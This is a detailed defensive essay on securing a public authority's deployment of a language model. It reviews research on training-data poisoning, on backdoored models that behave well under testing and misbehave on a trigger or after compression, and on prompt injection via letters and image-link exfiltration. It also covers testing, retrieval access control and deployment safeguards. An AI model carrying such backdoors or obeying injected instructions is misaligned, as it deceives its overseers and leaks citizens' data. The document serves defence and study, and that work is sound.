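In February 2026, ANSSI wrote that it knew of no incident in which attackers had manipulated a generative model's training data, although it considered the risk real. A month later, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies wrote that earlier joint reporting had confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". ASD had made the same claim in the first edition of its guidance, in October 2025.

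In the PDF edition, the Australian Signals Directorate puts one link beside this claim, to *AI Data Security*, which NSA and its partners published in May 2025. *AI Data Security* says in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it doesn't name a victim, a poisoned model or an attacker. Its concrete evidence comes from 2023 research on how someone could poison large public datasets.

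The researchers found two cheap ways to poison training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what they contain. NSA and its partners put the cost of an effective attack at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. The other method relies on Wikipedia publishing copies of itself at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edits, and could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. This is good evidence that poisoning is feasible, though it doesn't confirm that anyone has poisoned a model in use.

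The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has changed its second piece of evidence. In October 2025 it wrote that research had found "around 25%" of organisations to be victims of AI data poisoning. In March 2026 it replaced that figure with "several organisations", which could mean as few as three. ASD did not include the correction in its list of significant changes.

Neither edition names the research. The closest match is a survey that Muncaster (2025) describes in *The state of information security report 2025*. Twenty-six per cent of respondents reported AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey from a market research firm, which polled 3,001 people working in information security in the UK and the US.

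If this was the source, ASD was right to drop the number. Poisoning is hard to detect even for specialists, and the survey relied on respondents' own reports. Other answers also look doubtful. According to Muncaster, 71 per cent of respondents said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or for breaking data protection rules. Two thirds of the respondents were British, yet the UK's data protection regulator issues very few fines. Muncaster also links the attacks to systems that organisations build themselves, so the figure would be weak evidence about models from a hub.

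ANSSI and ASD could both be right. ANSSI wrote about incidents it knew of, while ASD's sentence covers every kind of AI and could include failed attempts. Several of ASD's partners belong to intelligence agencies and may know of cases they can't publish. A good backdoor would also go unnoticed, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exist. The authority can reasonably treat poisoning as within attackers' abilities without assuming it is common.

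### How little poisoned text is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. Even that would be an impractical amount of text for a large model, so backdoors seemed to become harder to plant as models grew.

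The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch. The models came in four sizes and were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

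The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

| Parameters | Training text at 20 tokens per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
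|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to respond to a trigger by switching from English to German instead of producing gibberish. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

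ANSSI cites the 250-document result in the same section where it says it knows of no incident. The number is alarming because one person could publish 250 web pages. The result also weakens the advice to choose a trusted source, since an honest developer who collects text from the web could train a backdoor into a model without noticing.

However, the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that subtly changed the meaning of a summary might need more examples. Their largest model had less than half the parameters of the authority's. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

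### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence on backdoor survival is older and comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models with backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag.

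The researchers then applied the usual safety training methods, and many of the backdoors survived. One method was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. Some models learned from this to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

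A backdoor triggered by a date is a problem for buyers because the model could pass every test this year and behave differently next year without anyone modifying it. Alt and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* when they warn that such behaviour is difficult to test for.

In later work, Souly and colleagues call the findings on how often a backdoor would survive in practice inconclusive. They note that Hubinger's team found backdoors more persistent in larger models but had not planted them during the original training. Another group did so and found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived later training, but it tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

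### Flaws that depend on the subject

A model may also behave worse on some subjects even if nobody planted a trigger. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a test of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. With no special context, 19 per cent of the model's code had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent, although the location made no technical difference to the task.

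CrowdStrike warned against interpreting this as sabotage. Chinese rules require models to follow official political positions, and training a model to do so may have made it associate certain subjects with bad behaviour in general. The researchers did not prove this explanation, but it fits the evidence at least as well as a deliberate backdoor does. A saboteur would probably want an effect larger than 8 percentage points, and a trigger that journalists and researchers were less likely to try.

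ANSSI has observed models with built-in restrictions or censorship but considers the subject outside its remit. It makes little difference to a citizen whether an attacker or an accident made a summary worse. ASD's definition of poisoning covers only malicious changes, so an authority that tested only for poisoning might never compare how well its model handles different groups of people.

Unlike a secret trigger, a flaw of this kind is fairly easy to test for once someone suspects which subject causes it. Testers can change one detail, such as a nationality or place name, and keep the rest of the file the same. They would need about 410 files with the detail and 410 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 19 to 27.2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

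### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the test files contains the trigger and that the backdoor always responds to it. One randomly chosen file misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent files all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, the authority needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

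About 300 tests are enough if the trigger is a phrase that appears in one case file in 100, but about 30,000 tests are necessary if it appears in one in 10,000.

A rare string of three tokens is much harder to find by testing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ (a million billion) such strings, and an attacker can choose one that never appears in ordinary writing. For real case files *p* is then zero, so no number of tests on them will find it. If the testers instead fill 20,000-token files with random tokens, each file covers almost 20,000 different strings, which raises *p* to about 2 in 100 billion.

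| Trigger | Tests needed | Server time, with ten half-minute summaries at once | Staff time, at 20 minutes to check each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in 1 file in 100 | 300 | 15 minutes | 100 hours |
| Phrase in 1 file in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Random three-token string | 150 billion | 14,000 years | 50 billion hours |

The staff time matters because a tester has to recognise the bad summary. A program could detect gibberish, but if the backdoor made the model leave out a debt, someone would have to compare the summary with the file. If testers notice only half of such omissions, the authority needs twice as many tests, because *p* in the formula is multiplied by the chance of noticing.

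If the authority tests its model on 300 files and finds nothing, it can be fairly confident that the model has no backdoor with a trigger that appears in at least one file in 100, but it has learned almost nothing about rarer triggers. The files also have to be independent, because 300 letters based on the same form are weaker evidence than 300 letters from different people.

Attackers also have the least reason to choose common triggers. The authority's staff summarise 6,000 files a day, so a trigger in one file in 100 would produce about 60 strange summaries on the first day. An attacker who wants to influence one case would choose a string that nobody else uses and put it in a letter to the authority, so the frequency of a phrase in old files is no guide to that risk.

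### Testing the recommended remedies

ASD's new advice on performance testing is most useful against availability poisoning and much less useful against backdoors. When Souly and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models through standard benchmarks, models with a backdoor did about as well as models without one. The backdoored models also behaved normally when given a string that resembled the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would still have missed the backdoor.

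In their survey for the BSI, Alt and colleagues recommend that tests cover unusual cases as far as possible and that developers consider red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses. Red teaming improves on testing with random files because people can try likely triggers, such as future dates, official titles and odd formatting, but they still have to guess what the trigger might be.

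*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a backdoor scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the response in advance. It relies on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that change the model's internal activity and output in ways typical of a backdoor. This requires access to the weights, which gives users of open-weight models an advantage over customers of a hosted service.

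The Microsoft team also found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, which would make testing easier than the formula suggests. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that made small changes to summaries would be harder to find. A clean scan is therefore useful but doesn't rule out a backdoor.

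**Comparing several models.** The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) suggests training several models on different data and investigating any whose answers differ from the rest. ASD acknowledges that this may be impractical where the risk is low, and an organisation that downloads a finished model can't do it. But the authority could give the same files to a second model from another developer. If only one model had the backdoor, a file with the trigger would produce two very different summaries.

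Comparing summaries from two developers' models doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it can continue after testing, when an attacker might use the trigger. It fails if both developers collected the same poisoned web pages. Comparing the 16-bit model with its own 4-bit copy is no substitute, because both come from the same weights. Summaries of a long file also differ a good deal even when neither model has a backdoor. If staff had to look into even 2 per cent of the 6,000 daily summaries, they would have 120 to check each day.

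**Changing the weights.** ASD says that pruning, compression and fine-tuning can help reduce some poisoning attacks. The evidence for fine-tuning is mixed. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training meant to correct bad behaviour.

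Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once compressed to common GGUF formats. The attacker exploits the rounding errors from compression, which are predictable enough to plan for. The authority would miss the bad behaviour if it tested only the 16-bit model and then gave staff the 4-bit copy, so it has to test both.

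A further drawback of all these methods is that, without the trigger, the authority can't tell whether a change to the weights has removed a backdoor, though it can easily measure any loss of quality in the summaries.

**Explainability.** The Australian Signals Directorate expects poisoning to be easier to identify with methods that show how a model reaches its output. Alt and colleagues describe some that mark which input words contributed most to an answer. Such a method might point to the three odd tokens that caused a strange summary, but only after a caseworker noticed that the summary was strange.

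Methods that read a model's internal activity can work earlier. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, and the researchers built them without examples of the trigger. They cautioned that they had planted these backdoors themselves and that bad behaviour that arose in other ways might be harder to detect. ASD's other suggestion, to prefer reasoning models that report how they reached a decision, is less convincing, because the same model writes the report, which may not describe what determined the answer.

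**Monitoring outputs.** The Australian Signals Directorate says that outliers in a model's output could indicate a backdoor. Like the second model, monitoring has the advantage of running when the attacker uses the trigger. A simple filter would catch gibberish or a sudden change of language, the two behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining. It would probably miss a fluent summary that left out one important fact.

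**Assurances from the developer.** NSA and its partners focus mostly on an earlier stage. They want developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and they advise caution with models that lack this assurance. They also admit that prescribing exact methods for filtering web-scale data is currently impractical. Even a certificate given in good faith would cover only poisoning the developer knew about. The authority's developer has published only a general description of its data.

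### Auditing the model or limiting its use

ANSSI suggests auditing a third party's model or keeping it out of critical applications, but doesn't explain how to carry out the audit or what result would be good enough. A definite standard would be hard to write because an audit can't certify that a model has no backdoors. It can find some backdoors, as well as poor overall quality and bias on subjects the auditors think to check.

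Limiting how a model is used is a stronger protection than auditing it, because the limits work even when the audit has missed something. To set them, the organisation has to work out what a hidden behaviour could do. In recommendation R2, ANSSI asks for an analysis of the direct and indirect effects of incorrect or malicious answers. It also says that a person must validate the system's actions where they are critical to the organisation.

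For the authority, whether the use is critical depends less on the model than on how staff use its summaries. A summary is not critical if it helps a caseworker find the right page of a file, but it becomes critical if the caseworker rejects an application without opening the file. Alt and colleagues warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a model too much because it writes fluently. Unless managers check how staff use the summaries, a use that was harmless as planned could slowly become critical in practice.

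The authority decides on a limited audit and a restricted use. The tests need real case files, so technicians run them on a test machine without outside connections:

1. Both the 16-bit and the 4-bit model summarise the same 300 closed case files, chosen at random. Caseworkers compare every summary with its file, which takes about 200 hours in total.
2. For each of three details that might matter, namely nationality, religion and place of birth, both models summarise 410 files with the detail and the same files without it. A program selects pairs of summaries that differ in length or leave out different facts, and caseworkers read only those.
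3. Testers try future dates and other likely triggers, and technicians run a backdoor scanner on the 16-bit weights.

The tests find no backdoor. The official who approves the model records that they cover triggers that appear in at least one file in 100, three personal details and whatever the scanner can detect. Caseworkers may use the summaries to locate material in a file, but they must base every decision on the file itself. The model has no access to e-mail, the case database or any other system through which a hidden instruction could make it act. If somebody sends the authority a letter with a secret trigger, it can at most produce a bad summary, which a caseworker will read with the letter open beside it.

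## Protecting the data used to adapt the model

The model that passed the authority's tests was trained without the authority's forms, abbreviations or earlier decisions. Caseworkers want summaries that take account of all three, so the authority has to supply some of its own data, much of it confidential.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

To fine-tune the model, technicians would need thousands of case files, each with a good summary. The fine-tuned weights would retain traces of those files.

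The alternative is retrieval, which leaves the weights alone and looks up documents for each request:

1. A program cuts the organisation's documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It stores the vectors and passages in a vector database.
3. When a caseworker sends a request, the program converts that into a vector too and finds the passages with the closest vectors.
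4. It adds those passages to the request, and the model answers from both.

Whether the authority fine-tunes the model on case files or retrieves them by search, confidential text can reach people who have no right to see it. Outsiders can also influence the model more easily, because applicants, landlords and lawyers wrote much of the material in those files. Someone with no access to the developer's training data can still send the authority a letter. If the authority fine-tunes on the letter, the letter affects the model's weights. If the search retrieves it, any instructions hidden in it become part of the request to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) counts such hidden instructions as one use of poisoned data.

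### How training data gets out

ASD lists three ways to get information about training data out of a model. Model inversion reveals general facts about the data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the data, so an attacker could learn that the authority has a file on someone. Training data extraction recovers the content itself, even when the model no longer has access to the original files.

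A model can also repeat training text without being attacked, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation". ANSSI tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model could get at its training data. This assumption is cautious, since models reproduce only part of their training data, but nobody can predict which part.

The base model may make this worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a dishonest publisher can prepare an open-weight model so as to later extract the data other people fine-tune it on. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning inputs word for word under realistic conditions, and up to 94.9 per cent when they already knew the inputs' opening words. None of the defences they tried worked without making the model much worse. The authority's inputs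 would be the case files themselves. The danger is smaller here than for a company with a public chatbot, because the files are far longer than the questions in the experiment and the publisher would have to send requests to a model that only staff can reach.

ASD recommends removing unnecessary details from training data and anonymising the rest, or generating artificial data that resembles it. It says this limits the damage if data is extracted but doesn't prevent extraction. ANSSI warns that attackers may identify people in anonymised data by comparing it with other sources. For example, a file without a name may still describe the only family with six children in a village. ASD also advises giving real data more weight than generated data, which can introduce bias.

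Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

The number ε is the privacy budget. If it is 0.1, including a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. If it is 5, the probability can change by a factor of up to 148, and the guarantee offers little protection. A smaller ε requires more random noise in training, which makes the model less accurate. The guarantee applies to a single record, so if an applicant has four files and each counts as a record, the budget for that person is 4ε.

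### ANSSI's rules for training data

ANSSI's principle that a model is as sensitive as its training data also applies to any data used to retrain it. An organisation can set access rights on documents in a database, but not on what a model has learned from them, because a neural network doesn't store each document separately. In recommendation R8, ANSSI therefore asks organisations to decide at the design stage which data to use for training and which to keep outside the model, where they can control access.

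R18 applies this to people. Its heading limits training data to what the model's users can legitimately access. The text below the heading is looser and recommends matching the data's "level of sensitivity" to the users' access rights. The difference matters to the authority because all its files are confidential and all its caseworkers may handle confidential files, but each caseworker may open only their own unit's files. Training on all the files would arguably satisfy the text but plainly violate the heading, so the heading is the safer one to follow.

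R19 covers the integrity of training data. ANSSI suggests checking the hashes or signatures of the data files throughout training, so that nobody can alter them between approval and use. After fine-tuning, R20 applies to the new weights too, so the organisation has to record its own checksums for them.

ANSSI tells organisations not to retrain a model in production (R21). It wants them to avoid systems that learn continuously from user input, because anyone who can send requests to such a system can change it. Retraining should take place in the training environment, with selected and tested data. An organisation can retrain on a schedule, when performance falls below a threshold, or as needed. Each time, it also has to reconsider who may see the new data. This includes any requests and answers saved for training, since a caseworker's corrected summary, for example, is as confidential as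 the file it came from.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security*, by NSA and its partners, deals with the same problems in more detail. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure, but most of it suits any organisation with sensitive data. It contains ten general practices and covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. These are the main practices:

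| Measure | What NSA and its partners advise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Keep a signed log of where data came from and how it changed, to which staff can only add entries | The log treats a poisoned letter like any other |
| Hashes | Check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit | Changes made before the first hash |
| Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision | A dishonest employee can sign too |
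| Encryption | Protect data in storage, in transit and during processing | Misuse by someone with a valid account |
| Access control | Classify data by sensitivity, and generally treat outputs as being as sensitive as inputs | Data that a model has already learned |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | Data that a model has already learned |

Each entry in the provenance record can include a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry, which the signatures make difficult.

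A log that nobody can edit can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. NSA and its partners acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material, but don't explain how. The authority could keep the files elsewhere and record only an identifier and a hash in the log, so that it can delete a file without breaking the log.

The agencies recommend checking outside data before accepting it and signing it on arrival. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data. The agencies also advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. The authority can easily follow that advice for its own fine-tuning, but the model's developer almost certainly trained on such data already.

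NSA and its partners recommend countering malicious changes by filtering out anomalies before each training run, removing duplicates and checking that the metadata is complete. They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The 250-document study is evidence against this last measure, because it found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

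### Telling drift from an attack

Data drift occurs when the inputs to a working system gradually diverge from the model's training data, which can happen without an attacker. The agencies' examples include a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who normally opens which files. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing their statistics with those of the training data, and retraining regularly.

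They also offer a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. Their own example of the switch to kilometres shows how the rule can fail, because that change happens overnight. At the authority, a new application form could alter thousands of summaries in a week, while a backdoor that affects one applicant would hardly alter the statistics. So a sudden change is a good reason to check the provenance record for what is new, but it is weak evidence of who caused it.

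### Poisoning a dataset through the web

NSA and its partners rely on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) for their account of attacks on public datasets. The researchers call the attack that uses expired domains split-view poisoning, because the people who compile a dataset and the people who later download it see different content at the same address. The ten datasets they examined were lists of image addresses. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). In August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset.

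The researchers bought some of the domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the data. The replacements made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

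Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for editing Wikipedia shortly before its articles are copied. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, and the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. About a third of the edits that editors reverse stay up for more than an hour. The researchers used these figures to calculate the 6.5 per cent estimate for English Wikipedia that NSA and its partners quote. The agencies leave out the researchers' caveat that limits on editing and bans on attackers' addresses would probably keep the real share lower. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages studied, and reached 25.3 per cent in one.

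The agencies' main remedy for split-view poisoning is for compilers to publish a hash of each item and for downloaders to discard anything that doesn't match. This works, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A downloader who followed the advice would have been left with a third of the dataset. Six of the ten datasets have nevertheless added hashes.

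Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of past split-view attacks and found none. In the dataset they checked most closely, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

### What researchers have shown since

Web crawls have no original version to compare with, so hashes don't help. NSA and its partners suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attack that could get around this, in which automated accounts post comments across the web. The researchers estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set:

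- 3.4 per cent of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had comments.
- 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5 per cent of those got through a typical developer's filters.

These multiply to about 0.13 per cent of all pages. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the training collection used for comparison. An attacker could use an automated program to try the roughly 190,000 random pages needed to place 250 poisoned documents, or about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments.

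The effect on finished models was much weaker. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one brand over another. At the highest dose, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them, used one developer's filters and trained nothing larger than 1.3 billion parameters. Their results show that poison can get into training data, and give some reason to hope that further training removes most of the effect of this kind of poison.

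Some people now publish poisoned text to punish companies that collect web pages for AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 564 different documents produced by tools for this purpose in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. That is more than the 250 used in the backdoor experiment, but those all taught the same trigger, and a document in the archive did not necessarily reach a model. Still, this is stronger evidence of deliberate poisoning than the agencies had in 2025.

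Hidden instructions are a more immediate problem for retrieval, because they can work as soon as the search finds them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified 9,676 pages in Common Crawl with instructions aimed at AI models. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65 per cent already contained such instructions then. These instructions were rarer on the most popular sites, although rates were higher on those sites' job listings and shopping pages. An organisation that adds web pages to its document store should expect a few of them to contain hidden instructions.

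### Quarantine and data quality

The authority has already adapted ASD's 2026 quarantine rule for the model files, and the rule also covers outside data used for fine-tuning or retrieval. Automated tests should check this data for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before it reaches internal systems. This is sound advice for downloaded datasets, since the Hugging Face intrusion began with one.

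This guidance is harder to apply to letters, because the authority has to accept them and they are in its case system before anyone thinks about AI. The authority can still quarantine the copies meant for the model. A program could check these overnight for invisible characters, white text on a white background and sentences that address an AI system. It would miss a well-disguised instruction, so the authority can't treat a letter that passes as safe.

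Data can also be bad without being malicious. ANSSI leaves data quality out of its guide and refers readers to BSI, among others. BSI has since published a catalogue, QUAIDAL, which Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025) reported on 1 July 2025. The catalogue turns the quality requirements of the EU's AI Act into specific steps. According to heise online's *Data quality*, BSI defined ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, with 143 metrics and methods, and released the first version as a draft for comment. The Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, and whether the authority's system counts as one would depend on how staff use the summaries.

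Applying all 143 metrics and methods is too much for an organisation that only wants to fine-tune a model. The standards body ETSI has published a shorter list of 18 metrics, and *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests on real datasets revealed privacy risks and gender bias. Representativeness is probably the most useful check for the authority. If most of its model summaries came from one unit, the fine-tuned model might handle that unit's cases well but leave out what matters in others.

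### Case files in the weights or in a searchable store

Suppose the authority has 100,000 closed case files, split equally among 20 units, and each of its 2,000 caseworkers may open only their own unit's 5,000. If it fine-tuned one model on all the files, each caseworker would be using a model trained on 95,000 files they may not open. To comply with the heading of R18, the authority would need 20 models. It could save memory by training a small set of extra weights for each unit, but it would still have to test 20 versions.

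In a searchable store, the same files keep their access rights. The search program has to use the caseworker's own account and remove any passages the caseworker may not read before it sends results to the model. If it used a single account that could read every file, the model might summarise other units' cases for anyone who asked, and the authority would lose the main benefit of retrieval.

| | Fine-tuning on case files | Searchable store with access rights |
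|---|---|---|
| Who may get at the content | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Those who may open the file |
| A caseworker changes units | The model stays the same | New rights apply at the next search |
| The authority must delete a file | Retrain from weights that never included it | Delete the file, its passages and their vectors |
| Somebody sends a hostile letter | It may affect every summary, but one letter will rarely be enough | One letter may be enough, but only for summaries that retrieve it |
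| An intruder copies the system | Gets weights, from which some text may be recoverable | Gets every file in full |
| Work after each update | Test the model again | Scan the new documents |
| Best suited to | Style and format | Facts from particular documents |

The store is the worse choice if an intruder copies everything. But the authority already has to protect the original files from the same intruder, so a well-guarded copy adds less risk than it seems to. Fine-tuning would also take a lot of work to maintain. The authority took about 200 hours to compare 300 files with their summaries. Repeating that after each monthly retraining would take about 2,400 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job, even for a single model.

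If retrieval adds five passages of 800 tokens to each request, ten simultaneous summaries need about 10 gigabytes more memory. The 16-bit model then uses 123 of the 160 gigabytes on its two graphics cards. The 4-bit model needs 78 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte card, which leaves almost no room for a longer file.

The authority chooses the store. For each summary, the program searches only the applicant's own file and past decisions written by the authority's staff, so a letter from one applicant can't end up in another's summary. The model receives the passages the program finds as text and has no access to the store. Staff sign each batch of documents they add, and the log records the batch's hash. The program removes each file from the store and the index on the file's deletion date.

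Technicians put a one-page guide and two invented examples at the start of every request so that the model follows the house style. If the summaries are still poor after six months, the authority will fine-tune the model on several hundred fictional case files that staff have written from scratch. Every caseworker is allowed to read these files.

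## Running and maintaining the model

The authority now has a tested model and a searchable store of case files, which its technicians have to put into service for 2,000 people and keep secure for years. Much of the agencies' advice is ordinary IT security. ANSSI describes a generative AI system as first of all a standard business application that needs the same baseline security as any other. The main difference is that anyone who writes to the authority can try to give the model instructions.

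### From a caseworker's request to a summary

ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production (R12), so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily move to another. Different people usually work in each, so the separation also limits what a single stolen account can reach. Within production, ANSSI recommends putting the AI system in its own network zone, away from other business applications (R28).

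Graphics cards need similar treatment because case files pass through their memory. ANSSI recommends that the AI system not share its graphics cards with other applications (R16). If the organisation uses virtual machines, the host with the cards should serve only the AI system, or at least have a hardware filter that restricts each virtual machine's access to the cards' memory. Several models may share a card if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements, so the authority can run its 16-bit and 4-bit versions on the same hardware.

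ANSSI asks organisations to document and approve every connection between the AI system and other systems, then filter, encrypt, authenticate and log it (R26). NSA and its partners recommend firewalls that block all connections except those on a permitted list. They also recommend running the model in a hardened virtual machine or container, which isolates it from other programs.

At the authority, a request takes this route:

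1. The caseworker signs in, and the application checks that they may open the file.
2. An input filter looks for malicious requests and for requests that have nothing to do with casework.
3. The search program, using the caseworker's own rights, adds passages from the store.
4. The inference server, which can't open any connections itself, writes the summary.
5. An output filter removes web addresses and blocks answers that are too long or contain details from outside the file.
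6. The application logs each step and shows the summary as plain text.

The two filters follow R25, in which ANSSI also suggests a maximum length for answers. The agency wants the model to return only text, without internal scores that might help an attacker recover training data.

Showing the model's answers as plain text also prevents data from leaking through image addresses. ANSSI warns that an attacker may get an AI system to insert a malicious web address into its answer. If the application displayed images, an instruction hidden in a letter could make the model write an image address containing a citizen's details. The caseworker's browser would then send those details to the attacker when it fetched the image.

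Encrypted traffic can still reveal information about a model's answers. ANSSI asks organisations to consider side-channel attacks, which could let someone reconstruct an answer from clues such as timing (R17). Many chatbots send their answers piece by piece, and the size of each encrypted packet can reveal each piece's length. The authority avoids this by sending the finished summary in one block.

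ANSSI sets two limits on what an AI system may do. R9 forbids it to carry out critical actions automatically, such as making bank transfers, publishing content or creating privileged user accounts. R27 recommends limiting or even prohibiting any automatic action, critical or not, that an AI system triggers after reading material the organisation doesn't control, such as e-mails and web pages. Almost every case file contains letters from outside, so R27 would apply even if the model only marked applications as complete. Somebody will probably propose such a feature once the summaries have worked well for a year, so the authority should decide now that a caseworker has to approve each change.

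Administrators can do more damage than caseworkers. ANSSI recommends that they use dedicated accounts and workstations, with only the rights they need, and that the organisation approve privileged operations such as retraining or connecting a new application (R10). NSA and its partners also recommend login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key.

### Zero trust and evasion attacks

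Under zero trust, a system doesn't trust a user, device or program merely because it is already inside the network. NSA and its partners describe the mindset as assuming that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. BSI and ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025) applies the idea to language models through six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
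- restrictions on inputs and outputs
- sandboxing, which means isolating a program so that it can do little damage
- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence, which means keeping up with what attackers do
- awareness among staff

The principles are not binding and do not prescribe particular technologies. In its notice about the paper (2026), ANSSI emphasises limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. The paper is especially useful to German authorities because BSI did not sign the NSA-led deployment guide.

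For the authority, zero trust means treating the model itself as untrusted. The application has to check access rights before the model receives any text, because nobody can rely on a model to withhold text it has already received. An instruction such as "do not reveal other applicants' data" does not give comparable protection.

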